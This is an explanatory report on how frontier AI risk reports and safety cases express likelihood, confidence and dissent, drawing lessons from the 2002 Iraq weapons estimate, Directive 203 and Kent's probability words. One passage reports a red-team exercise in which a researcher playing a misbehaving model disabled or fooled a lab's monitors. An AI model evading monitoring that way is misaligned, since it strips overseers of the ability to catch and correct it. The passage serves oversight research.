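# Expressing uncertainty and dissent in frontier AI risk assessments and safety cases

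## What a frontier AI risk assessment says, and to whom

A frontier AI risk assessment is a written judgment of how much harm a company's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) could do, given the safeguards around them. The companies that build these models, known as labs, write most of the assessments themselves. The assessments cover severe harms from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems acting against their makers' intentions, and automated research that advances faster than humans can control. Nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe on that scale, so assessors have to reason from tests, analogies and argument. They are often left unsure or disagree with one another, and there is no agreed way to express this uncertainty and disagreement in writing.

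### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to describe the model's tests, its safeguards and the risks found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is more than 200 pages long. Its topics range from weapons-related biology to coding benchmarks. Anthropic's staff ran most of the tests and used outside specialists for some.

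A risk report is a periodic document in which a lab judges the catastrophic risk from all its models and safeguards together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, commits the company to publishing one every three to six months. The first under that framework, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), covered the company's security controls and models it ran only internally, and gave an overall rating for each type of risk. System cards then draw on the latest risk report. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the summary's rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend) is a single line that refers the reader to the August risk report. Outsiders can write risk reports too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March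 2026)* (2026) with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Its main conclusion is called the top-level claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses the example "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two narrower claims support it, and each needs support from test results. The first is that the model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The second is that it poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. This is an inability argument, since it rests on what the model cannot do. If the model can do the harm, the lab has to argue that its controls would prevent it, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to try.

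The developer normally writes the safety case, though Barrett and colleagues want outsiders to challenge it because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Few complete examples exist. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on sabotage by the company's own models, is close to a safety case but deliberately avoids the term. "Safety case" might have implied that Anthropic had reduced the risk to a level fixed in advance, while the report only describes the level of risk observed. The distinction has since blurred, and the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is built around eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, much like a safety case.

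### Who signs and who reads

At Anthropic, in-house specialists carry out the assessment and draft the risk report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Ordinarily, neither body has to approve anything. Barrett and colleagues point out that the executives who make these decisions may have limited technical background, which makes the wording of the summary more important.

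Different readers also get different texts. Anthropic promises the full risk report to at least 200 employees and a version with minimal cuts to the rest of its regular-clearance staff. It redacts the public version for reasons such as trade secrets or public safety. Outside reviewers usually see more than the public does, but cannot always share it. METR published its high-level conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Regulators are another audience. Anthropic lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI among the regimes it has to satisfy. So a newspaper reader may see the word "low" without the two hundred pages of evidence that an engineer may get with it.

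### What one sentence leaves open

Take an invented sentence of the sort that might close an executive summary:

> We judge catastrophic risk from this model to be low.

A reader cannot tell from a rating of "low" catastrophic risk which event the assessors had in mind, or over what period. "Catastrophic" might mean a thousand deaths or the end of humanity. Anthropic uses it for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" and declines to adopt any statutory definition, so the same word in a legal filing may cover different events. The period matters just as much, because a steady risk of 0.1% a month comes to about 1.2% over a year and 11% over ten years. An assessor could call the monthly figure low without considering the ten-year one. In September 2026 the CBS News article *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*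 quoted a researcher at Anthropic, which was rating the catastrophic risk from its own models as low. The two statements need not conflict, since the researcher's is about AI in general and the company's is about its own models with their present safeguards.

The sentence also does not give a likelihood, which is how probable the assessors think the event is. "Low" could mean one chance in twenty or one in a million, a difference that matters far more for a pandemic than for a lost parcel.

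Another element is confidence, which is how well the assessors think the evidence and reasoning support their judgment. Barrett and colleagues explain it with a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day and whose forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in twenty. The resulting 95% confidence describes how reliable the forecasting is, and the forecast itself may also contain a probability. US intelligence agencies adopted rules separating likelihood from confidence after their mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

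Two people can share a likelihood and differ a great deal in confidence. Suppose Asha and Ben both put the chance of a catastrophe within a year at 1%. Asha has studied many comparable systems, and nothing she could plausibly learn next month would move her outside the range from 0.8% to 1.2%. Ben's figure hangs on whether the lab's monitoring software works as its designers describe. He is 90% sure that it does, in which case he puts the risk at 0.1%. If it does not, he puts the risk at 9.1%. His overall figure is

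0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 9.1% = 1%,

the same as Asha's. An executive who hears only "1%" from each of them misses something that bears on the decision. Ben should be asking for a test of the monitoring before release, because the result will send him towards 0.1% or 9.1%. Asha has no such test to ask for.

Real assessments do depend on questions like Ben's. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same, largely because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

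A reviewer can also reject the support for a rating without proposing a higher one. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its February conclusion on automated research. A lab can also let its confidence affect the rating itself. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic raised its misalignment rating by one step in August because it had become less certain, though it maintained that its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. A reader who saw only the new rating would have mistaken this for a change in likelihood.

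The sample sentence begins with "we", which hides dissent. Dissent here means a recorded disagreement with a conclusion, or with the argument for it, by someone who took part in or reviewed the assessment. It differs from low confidence, since everyone on a divided panel may be sure of their own answer. For example, ten experts on one panel might all say 1%, while on another panel five say 0.1% and five say 10%. The divided panel's arithmetic mean is 5.05%. Its geometric mean, a common way of pooling small probabilities, is the square root of 0.001 × 0.1, which is 0.01, or 1%, the same as the first panel's. If a lab reported "about 1%" for both, it would hide the hundredfold difference between the two estimates on the divided panel.

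The ordinary average can do the same to a minority. Ten experts at 0.1% and one at 10% also average 1%. The eleventh expert may have misread the question, or she may have found a hole in the safeguards that the others missed, and the reader can't tell which from the average. Something similar happened on a small scale when Anthropic had chemistry experts score how much Claude Mythos 5.1 helped them, from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, which is the standard for a 3. A third gave it 0. If the other two did score it 3, the mean is 2, a score that none of the three gave.

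People may also agree on a risk rating but disagree about the claims behind it, and a poll on the rating alone would not record that disagreement. Both teams that reviewed the pilot by Bowman and colleagues agreed with its level of risk but doubted parts of its argument and evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was low but called it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

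### Low in itself, or low beside everyone else's

A rating that states an event and its probability may still refer to either absolute or marginal risk. In Anthropic's current policy, absolute risk is the risk that remains with the lab's safeguards in place. Marginal risk is the risk a lab's models add to what other developers' models already pose. Suppose existing models create a 3% yearly chance of some disaster, and one more release would raise it to 3.2%. A lab might reasonably call the marginal risk of 0.2 percentage points low, but few people would call a 3.2% yearly chance of disaster low.

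Marginal risks can add up to much less than the total risk. Suppose ten labs each offer an equally dangerous model, and any one of the ten would be enough to create the whole 3% risk. Each lab can then truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would change almost nothing, so the ten marginal risks add up to about zero even though the total risk is 3%. In its February report, Anthropic addresses this by defining "absolute" risk slightly differently from the policy, as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

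There is still a real argument for considering marginal risk. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these versions came with a commitment to pause. Anthropic now argues that if one careful lab stops while others carry on with weaker protections, the world could become less safe. But every lab can make this argument about every other. The policy contains some protection against abuse. Anthropic undertakes to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small, and the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report if marginal reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

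### Why "safe" or "unsafe" is too little to decide on

Although a deployment decision eventually comes down to yes or no, and safety cases usually have a yes-or-no claim at the top, the people deciding can also release a model to vetted users only, add safeguards, or wait for another test. Which of these makes sense depends on where the doubt lies. Anthropic found it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 could significantly help a person with basic training make a known biological or chemical weapon, so it applied the protections for a model that can. A yes-or-no verdict on the capability would have left out this doubt, which was the reason for the precaution.

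The severity of the possible harm has the same effect. A lab can correct an ordinary product failure after release, but it may have no such chance after a catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues therefore hold that safety claims should require more confidence when the potential harm is greater. Engineering standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much checking each level of danger requires. Frontier AI has no such standards, so each developer decides for itself when it has checked enough.

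Experience doesn't help much either. If every release carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, a lab would still have about a one in eight chance of getting through twenty releases without one (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). To show from a clean record alone, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below 0.1% per release, it would need about 3,000 comparable releases. Labs therefore rely on expert judgment. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) had written in its policy's update log that ruling out one threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

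Assessors relying on judgment can also miss an entire route to harm. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The February assessors had not considered them, and Anthropic later raised its rating for that month. It found no clearly concerning misuse, but concluded that other such gaps had become more likely. Estimating probabilities more carefully would not have fixed this omission. A note on what the assessors had and had not examined might have given outsiders something to question.

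Finally, the company that makes the judgment earns money if the answer is yes. Anthropic concedes in its scaling policy that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", and it bars outside reviewers from holding a financial interest in the company. Its share-offering papers also warn investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026). This doesn't show that a particular rating is wrong, but it gives readers good reason to want the evidence and the objections along with the verdict, and the lab may control access to both. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report for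 METR. Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither.

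## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate and the rules written after it

Intelligence agencies have had far longer than AI labs to learn how to express uncertainty about grave dangers, and many of their current rules go back to one mistaken estimate. In October 2002, the US agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of joint judgment, on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003. Inspectors later found no militarily significant stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

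The 2002 estimate expressed the agencies' doubts through probability words, confidence levels, an admission that information was missing, and dissents from named agencies. But some of its boldest sentences were unqualified, the main dissent came at the end, and officials left out much of the doubt when they prepared a version for the public.

### How the agencies worded the estimate

The Parliament of Australia's *Appendix F* reproduces the estimate's opening summary, the key judgments, as the White House released it in 2003. The drafters began with "We judge that", which marks an assessment, but in the next sentence they stated as fact that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". A CIA biological weapons analyst later told the Senate Intelligence Committee that using "we assess" in that second sentence would have been more accurate.

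The key judgments ended with a list of confidence levels. The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, and low confidence about when Saddam Hussein would use them. They gave no reasons for these ratings. The National Intelligence University, which teaches US intelligence staff, counts the estimate among those with "unexplained confidence language".

The confidence list also changed one of the judgments. The main text says that without nuclear material from abroad, Iraq "probably would not be able to make a weapon until ...", while the list says Iraq "is likely to have a weapon by 2007 to 2009". This turned the earliest likely date for a weapon into a date by which Iraq would likely have one, so a reader of the list would have been more worried.

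The agencies did write that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes, but they put this right after a judgment that they were seeing only a portion of Iraq's efforts because Iraq was hiding the rest. A reader would naturally conclude that the truth was worse than the estimate. The Senate committee objected that the agencies had not explained the other possibility, that they saw little because the programmes were dormant.

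Intelligence agencies argued hardest about why Iraq had been trying to buy tens of thousands of aluminium tubes. CIA analysts believed that Iraq wanted them for the rotors of gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. Specialists at the Energy Department thought the tubes were poorly suited to that use. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research accepted their view and thought the tubes were much more likely to be for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq was trying to buy so many and taking so little care to hide it.

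The Energy Department's dissent was one bracketed sentence at the end of a bullet point that began "Most agencies believe". The State Department bureau's dissent came after several passages about terrorism and the last of the key judgments. An annex contained more of the bureau's reasoning on page 84, along with its opinion that the claims about Iraq seeking uranium in Africa were "highly dubious".

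The phrase "most agencies" also gave a poor picture of how opinion was divided. It meant the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and two agencies that collect signals and images but do not analyse intelligence from all sources. The four agencies that do such analysis split two to two on the tubes. Three of those four thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, including the Energy Department, which thought so for reasons other than the tubes.

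The estimate did not record every disagreement. Air Force intelligence dissented from the judgment that Iraq's new drones were probably meant to spread biological agents. It thought they were mainly for reconnaissance. A State Department analyst told the committee that he also disagreed with the majority, but had not joined the Air Force's dissent because the process moved so fast. The drafters circulated their first version on 23 September and had final approval on 1 October, although such estimates typically took three to six months. They skipped outside review, and the vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the estimates, told the committee that outsiders could only have supplied "an amen chorus".

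### How the caveats disappeared from the white paper

Three days after the estimate, the CIA published an unclassified counterpart, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). Its key judgments closely follow those in the secret estimate, so the differences are easy to see.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | "We judge that all key aspects" of the programme are active | "All key aspects" of it are active |
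| Concealment | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts | "Baghdad hides large portions" of them |
| Chemical stockpile | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 tons, possibly 500 | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | The Energy Department thinks they are probably not for the nuclear programme | "Some believe" they are probably for conventional weapons |
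| Drones | Air Force intelligence disputes that they are mainly for chemical or biological attack | "Most analysts believe" they are probably for biological attack |

Readers of the white paper could not have known that the "some" who doubted the tubes included the government's own nuclear experts. The white paper omitted the dissent on the drones entirely. It also added the words "potentially against the US Homeland" to the estimate's passage on ways Iraq could deliver biological agents. In the estimate, the agencies had tied attacks on the US homeland to particular circumstances, chiefly a regime that feared for its survival.

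The officials responsible gave the committee fairly ordinary reasons. One had told the drafters to avoid "we" because nobody had decided whose name would go on the paper, and he regarded this as a point of style. Others said they never mention disagreements between agencies in public documents, since Iraq might learn from them that rockets made a believable cover story. Neither reason required dropping the uncertainty. A 1998 white paper on Iraq had used "we" only once and still kept its doubts, in phrases such as "the evidence strongly suggests".

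AI labs also publish shortened versions of longer documents, and have good reasons to withhold some details. The experience with the Iraq paper suggests comparing the public text with the full one, specifically to see whether any statements of doubt were dropped. An editor who removes a chemical recipe from a risk report can keep the statement of confidence, and can usually say that a reviewer disagreed even if the technical reason has to stay secret.

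According to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, some reports written after October, including the CIA's analysis of Iraq's December 2002 weapons declaration to the United Nations, also left out the State Department bureau's dissent on uranium.

### What the three inquiries found

In July 2004, the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that most of the estimate's major key judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it, and that the agencies had not explained their uncertainties to policymakers. The committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused these problems. It also concluded that haste had not caused them, although more time might have removed some minor errors.

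Its most useful idea for writers of long technical arguments is "layering", building one assessment on another without carrying the doubts forward. Analysts had treated the presence of a particular tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity, and largely for that reason they judged that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then concluded from these possible shipments that Iraq had restarted production and held as much as 500 tons of chemical agent, much of it added in the previous year. Each inference may have been defensible when an analyst first made it, but readers of the last one could not see that it depended on how analysts had interpreted the truck.

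The committee also said that the agencies presumed so strongly that Iraq had weapons that nobody used their methods for challenging assumptions, such as appointing a devil's advocate. Collectors tended to discount sources who denied that Iraq had weapons, and analysts attributed missing evidence to successful concealment. Some of the people best placed to object never got a proper hearing. The CIA tested the aluminium tubes without inviting the Energy Department's experts, and one of its analysts explained, "we funded it. It was our testing." The agencies had argued about the tubes since the spring of 2001, but George Tenet, who headed both the CIA and the wider group of intelligence agencies, told the committee that he learned of the dissent only in September 2002.

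In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported the same month on the government's Iraq dossier of September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee, which writes Britain's top-level assessments, had warned about the limits of the intelligence, but these warnings did not reach the public. RFE/RL (2004) reported that Butler thought the wording may have left readers believing in "fuller and firmer intelligence than was the case". He also criticised the dossier's best-known claim, that Iraq could deploy some weapons within 45 minutes. According to a summary by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, the review found that officials had pushed the intelligence to its "outer limits" but that politicians had not deliberately distorted it. Butler recommended that the agencies review their conventions for expressing uncertainty and minority views, but he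 did not prescribe a vocabulary.

The Robb–Silberman commission, appointed by President George W. Bush, reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. Like the Senate committee, it thought that analysts were too attached to their assumptions and had come to demand proof that Iraq did not have weapons. It also found the president's daily briefings more alarmist and less nuanced than the estimate. Their repetition and eye-catching headlines had made a few doubtful reports look like a growing body of evidence, so even a reader who saw every caveat could have been misled about how many independent sources there were.

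### The reforms and the probability table

Congress acted before the commission had finished. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created a Director of National Intelligence above the separate agencies. It required the director to assign someone to ensure that agencies carried out alternative analysis, in which a team argues for a different reading of the evidence. The act also required regular checks on finished reports, including whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". It provided for an official to hear analysts' complaints of bias or political interference, a role that became the analytic ombudsman.

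Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007, turned these provisions into working standards. The version now in force is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Amendments since 2015 have dealt with the ombudsman's position and annual training.

The directive gives analysts two interchangeable sets of seven probability terms. Attempts to fix the meaning of such words go back at least to the CIA's Sherman Kent in the 1960s. Britain has a comparable scale, the probability yardstick. It belongs to the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, a post the government created after the Butler review. The table compares the American terms with the version of the yardstick that the Ministry of Defence published in 2023.

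| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost no chance / remote | 1–5% | remote chance | up to about 5% |
| very unlikely / highly improbable | 5–20% | highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| unlikely / improbable | 20–45% | unlikely | about 25–35% |
| roughly even chance / roughly even odds | 45–55% | realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| likely / probable | 55–80% | likely or probable | about 55–75% |
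| very likely / highly probable | 80–95% | highly likely | about 80–90% |
| almost certain / nearly certain | 95–99% | almost certain | about 95% and above |

The American ranges touch, so an analyst who thinks an event has exactly a 20% chance may call it either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps, which keep neighbouring terms some distance apart but force an analyst with an estimate of 22% to round it up or down. "Realistic possibility" is the oddest of the British phrases, since it covers only chances a little below even, while in ordinary speech people might use it for any chance from 5% upwards.

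A bigger difficulty for AI is that the scales in the table barely distinguish between low probabilities. The American scale stops at 1%, so it has no term for a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in ten thousand. On the British scale, that is a "remote chance", as is one in twenty-five. These scales suit questions such as whether a government will fall this year. A lab that adopted either of them unchanged would have a single phrase for most of the range in which it is trying to show that catastrophic risk lies.

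The directive separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on things like the quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. An analyst who states a confidence level must not put it in the same sentence as a degree of likelihood. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" breaks the rule. An acceptable version would be:

> An attack this year is unlikely. We have high confidence in this judgment, because three independent sources support it.

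Giving the reason for a confidence level matters as much as stating the confidence level and the likelihood in separate sentences. Analysts must explain what causes their uncertainty and how it affects the judgment, and where appropriate they should name developments that would change that uncertainty. The directive does not require them to use a confidence level.

Under the rules, analysts should also state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap in the information, and explain what follows if it is wrong. In 2002, an analyst might have written, "If the tubes are for rockets, the case for a revived nuclear programme is much weaker." Analysts should also set out plausible alternative explanations, especially when a judgment is very uncertain or when an unlikely event would have a large impact. Most of the risks in an AI lab's report meet at least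 one of these conditions.

The directive gives less detail on dissent. It says that significant differences of judgment between agencies should be fully considered and brought "to the attention of customers". It does not specify where in the document they should appear, so drafters could still put a specialist's objection on page 84. It also does not instruct drafters to tell readers which agency has the most expertise.

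Britain also changed the layout of its assessments. *Iraq WMD assessments, July to September 2002*, part of the Chilcot inquiry's report on the war, quotes testimony that every Joint Intelligence Committee assessment since the Butler review has had a box on its front page. The box sets out the strengths and weaknesses of the intelligence beside the key judgments, so a minister who reads only that page sees both.

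### The Iran estimate of 2007

The first prominent test of the reformed process was an estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, whose key judgments the government released in December 2007. The drafters opened with a note explaining that terms such as "probably" and "very likely" meant a greater than even chance, while "unlikely" and "remote" meant less than even (extract reposted by cyberwar.nl). They gave no percentages, which came only with the 2015 directive. They also defined their confidence levels and printed their new judgments beside those of 2005, so that readers could see what had changed.

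The agencies now judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They noted that the Energy Department and the National Intelligence Council had only moderate confidence that the halt covered the entire programme. This dissent about confidence was clear and specific, and it appeared close to the claim it qualified.

The estimate still misled much of the public into believing that the danger had passed, because a footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" as only weapon design and covert uranium work. This excluded the uranium enrichment that Iran carried out openly, although producing enriched uranium is usually the hardest part of making a bomb. Mike McConnell, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate two months later that he would have worded the summary differently.

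The judgment has held up fairly well. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, with only some activities afterwards. Readers still misunderstood the judgment, even though its confidence level and the dissent were stated, because they did not know which event it was about. Labs could easily cause the same kind of misunderstanding if they define a word like "catastrophic" or "sabotage" only in a footnote.

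The drafters also wrote sentences that the current directive would forbid. In one, they judged with "moderate confidence" that Iran "probably" would be able to produce enough enriched uranium for a weapon between 2010 and 2015. It is hard to tell whether the doubt is about Iran's engineers or the agencies' sources.

### Whether the rules made analysis better

We can't observe what would have happened after 2004 without the reforms, so the evidence is indirect. The best evidence on accuracy comes from Canada. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened. They measured discrimination, which is how well analysts distinguished events that would happen from those that would not, and calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities matched how often the events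 happened. If an analyst is well calibrated, about 80% of the events she gives an 80% chance happen.

The analysts did very well on both. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, and when analysts were miscalibrated, they were mostly underconfident. An underconfident analyst might give a 70% probability to each of a set of events, 85% of which then occur. Mandel and Barnes found more underconfidence on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy, which may mean that analysts hedge when they expect an important reader. Because the error was systematic, the researchers could correct much of it afterwards by moving the probabilities closer to 0% or 100%.

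This result is encouraging for the use of explicit probabilities, but it doesn't show that Directive 203 works, because the analysts were Canadian and weren't compared with a group working without such rules. They were also forecasting events that could be checked later. The central claims about Iraq concerned hidden facts in the present, where a shared presumption can mislead every analyst at once. Forecasts of AI catastrophes can't be scored yet because there are no outcomes to score them against. A lab could score smaller forecasts, such as whether a model will pass a test by spring or whether outside testers will get past a safeguard within a month.

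Other researchers have asked whether anyone can tell when a report meets the directive's standards. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, questioned whether the official method of scoring reports was reliable (different raters would agree) and valid (the scores measured real quality). The same year, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues tested reliability in *Better Together* by having fifteen raters apply criteria based on the directive to 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. Individual ratings had poor reliability even after training. Averages across groups of raters had good to excellent reliability, and the researchers advised using at least three raters per report.

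A standard formula shows why averaging helps. If one rater's scores have reliability *r*, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the average of *k* raters has reliability

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

If one rater's reliability is 0.4 (an invented value), the average of three raters has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8, or about 0.67, and the average of fifteen has about 0.91. Reliability rises because individual quirks cancel out, but averaging does not remove mistakes that all the raters share, which were the main problem in 2002. High reliability also doesn't answer van Gelder's question about validity, because a report can meet every standard of presentation and still reach the wrong answer.

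### The 2025 dismissals and what has changed since

Rules about wording do little if analysts fear for their jobs, and in 2025 an unwelcome judgment put this to the test. The Trump administration was deporting people under the Alien Enemies Act, a law from 1798, on the grounds that Venezuela's government was working with the gang Tren de Aragua. The National Intelligence Council disagreed. As quoted in The Hill's *Gabbard fires top National Intelligence Council officials*, it wrote that the Venezuelan government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and "is not directing" its operations in the United States. (Whether "probably" also covers the second half of that sentence is unclear, even with the directive's table to hand.)

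*What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes leaked emails in which the acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, asked analysts to "rethink" their assessment of the gang. It points out that officials can make such requests for legitimate reasons as well as political ones. The declassified judgment still contradicted the administration's case, and Gabbard's office released it after two Democratic members of Congress asked. About a week later, she dismissed the council's acting chair, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Her office told AP that they had opposed President Trump, without giving examples.

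Gabbard's office presented the dismissals as a way to end political bias, and their timing does not prove why she made them. But other analysts could see that two officials had lost their posts soon after their council contradicted the president in public. The process protected the text of the judgment but not the officials. The ombudsman could hardly have protected them, since he or she works inside the director's own office, with a mandate to counsel, arbitrate and open inquiries. The directive also normally requires analysts from other agencies to try their own agency's procedures first.

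The system has weakened further since then. Banco and Landay (2026) report in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that the CIA stopped co-authoring assessments with the council in 2025, amid tension with Gabbard's office. As a result, decision-makers received fewer of the reports that combine different agencies' views and allow one agency to formally dissent from another. The CIA has recently resumed co-authoring some assessments. Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and her acting successor, Bill Pulte, removed roughly 50 staff from the office within days, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*.

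Outside the Beltway's *CIA Concerns* (2026) quotes a report in The Atlantic on a yearly survey by the CIA's ombudsman. According to the report, the number of staff worried about political influence on analysis has risen significantly since Trump returned to office. The survey is voluntary, and neither the results nor the number of respondents is public, so outsiders can't tell from it how common the worry is.

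### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

Intelligence analysts do not profit from the decisions they inform. A CIA analyst who was sure about the tubes earned the same salary whether or not the United States invaded Iraq. Her career might suffer if she annoyed the wrong people, but her agency had no product to sell. An AI lab sells the model its specialists assess, and the executive who accepts the assessment is also responsible for the company's revenue.

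Iraq analysts feared missing a threat, especially after the attacks of September 2001, and each caveat they lost made the danger look more certain. A lab under commercial pressure has the opposite incentive, and would be more likely to lose the caveats that make safety look less certain. The directive's rules on wording would help with careless drafting in either direction. They are a weaker defence against a writer with a financial reason to prefer one answer, because she can choose "very unlikely" over "unlikely" without breaking any rule.

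Intelligence agencies also have rivals inside the same government. The State Department's bureau reported to the Secretary of State, so the head of the CIA could overrule it but could not edit its opinion. Teams within a lab, by contrast, all answer to the same chief executive. Outside reviewers such as METR come closest to the bureau's position, but they depend on the lab for access and usually publish their objections in a separate document. The bureau's 2002 dissent appeared in the estimate itself, at the end of the key judgments.

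## How readers interpret words such as "unlikely" and "low risk"

Directive 203 attaches percentages to its probability terms because people can read the same term very differently. Sherman Kent, a member of the CIA's Board of National Estimates, found this out by accident. In March 1951, a National Intelligence Estimate drafted under the board's oversight warned that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility".

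In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that a few days after the estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. Their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance, although they had all worked on the text and agreed to it. Kent wondered whether the board had really agreed on any of the office's 28 earlier estimates.

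He and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a chart to fix the problem. Their first version assigned odds to eleven phrases, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could justify. They then started from the odds instead and used only five steps.

| Term | Chance | Leeway either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
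| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent kept the word "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and wanted writers to use it without any modifier, such as "serious" or "distinct". He also saw a problem with phrases like "we believe it likely". If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, together they mean 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%. Hardly any writer intends that, so Kent would have let "likely" alone express the odds.

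The chart never became official. Some senior people ignored it, many laughed, and the colleagues Kent called "poets" objected on principle. They thought that a writer on speculative matters could convey only a general sense, and they liked phrases such as "may well". Kent sided with the "mathematicians", who wanted each phrase to stand for definite odds. But he admitted that there were probably as many poets among the readers as among the writers, and that these readers might miss a writer's precision.

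Wark's survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement about other expressions. Such a phrase had already contributed to a disaster, the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. According to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018), the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the invasion about a 30% chance of success but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". The officer who drafted the report expected readers to understand this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable.

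### How wide the meanings are

Psychologists began measuring these differences systematically in the decades after Kent's essay. Wallsten and Budescu summarise the early work, much of it their own, in *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (1995). In one experiment, twenty people used 111 different phrases to describe the chances shown on eleven spinners (wheels divided into coloured sectors).

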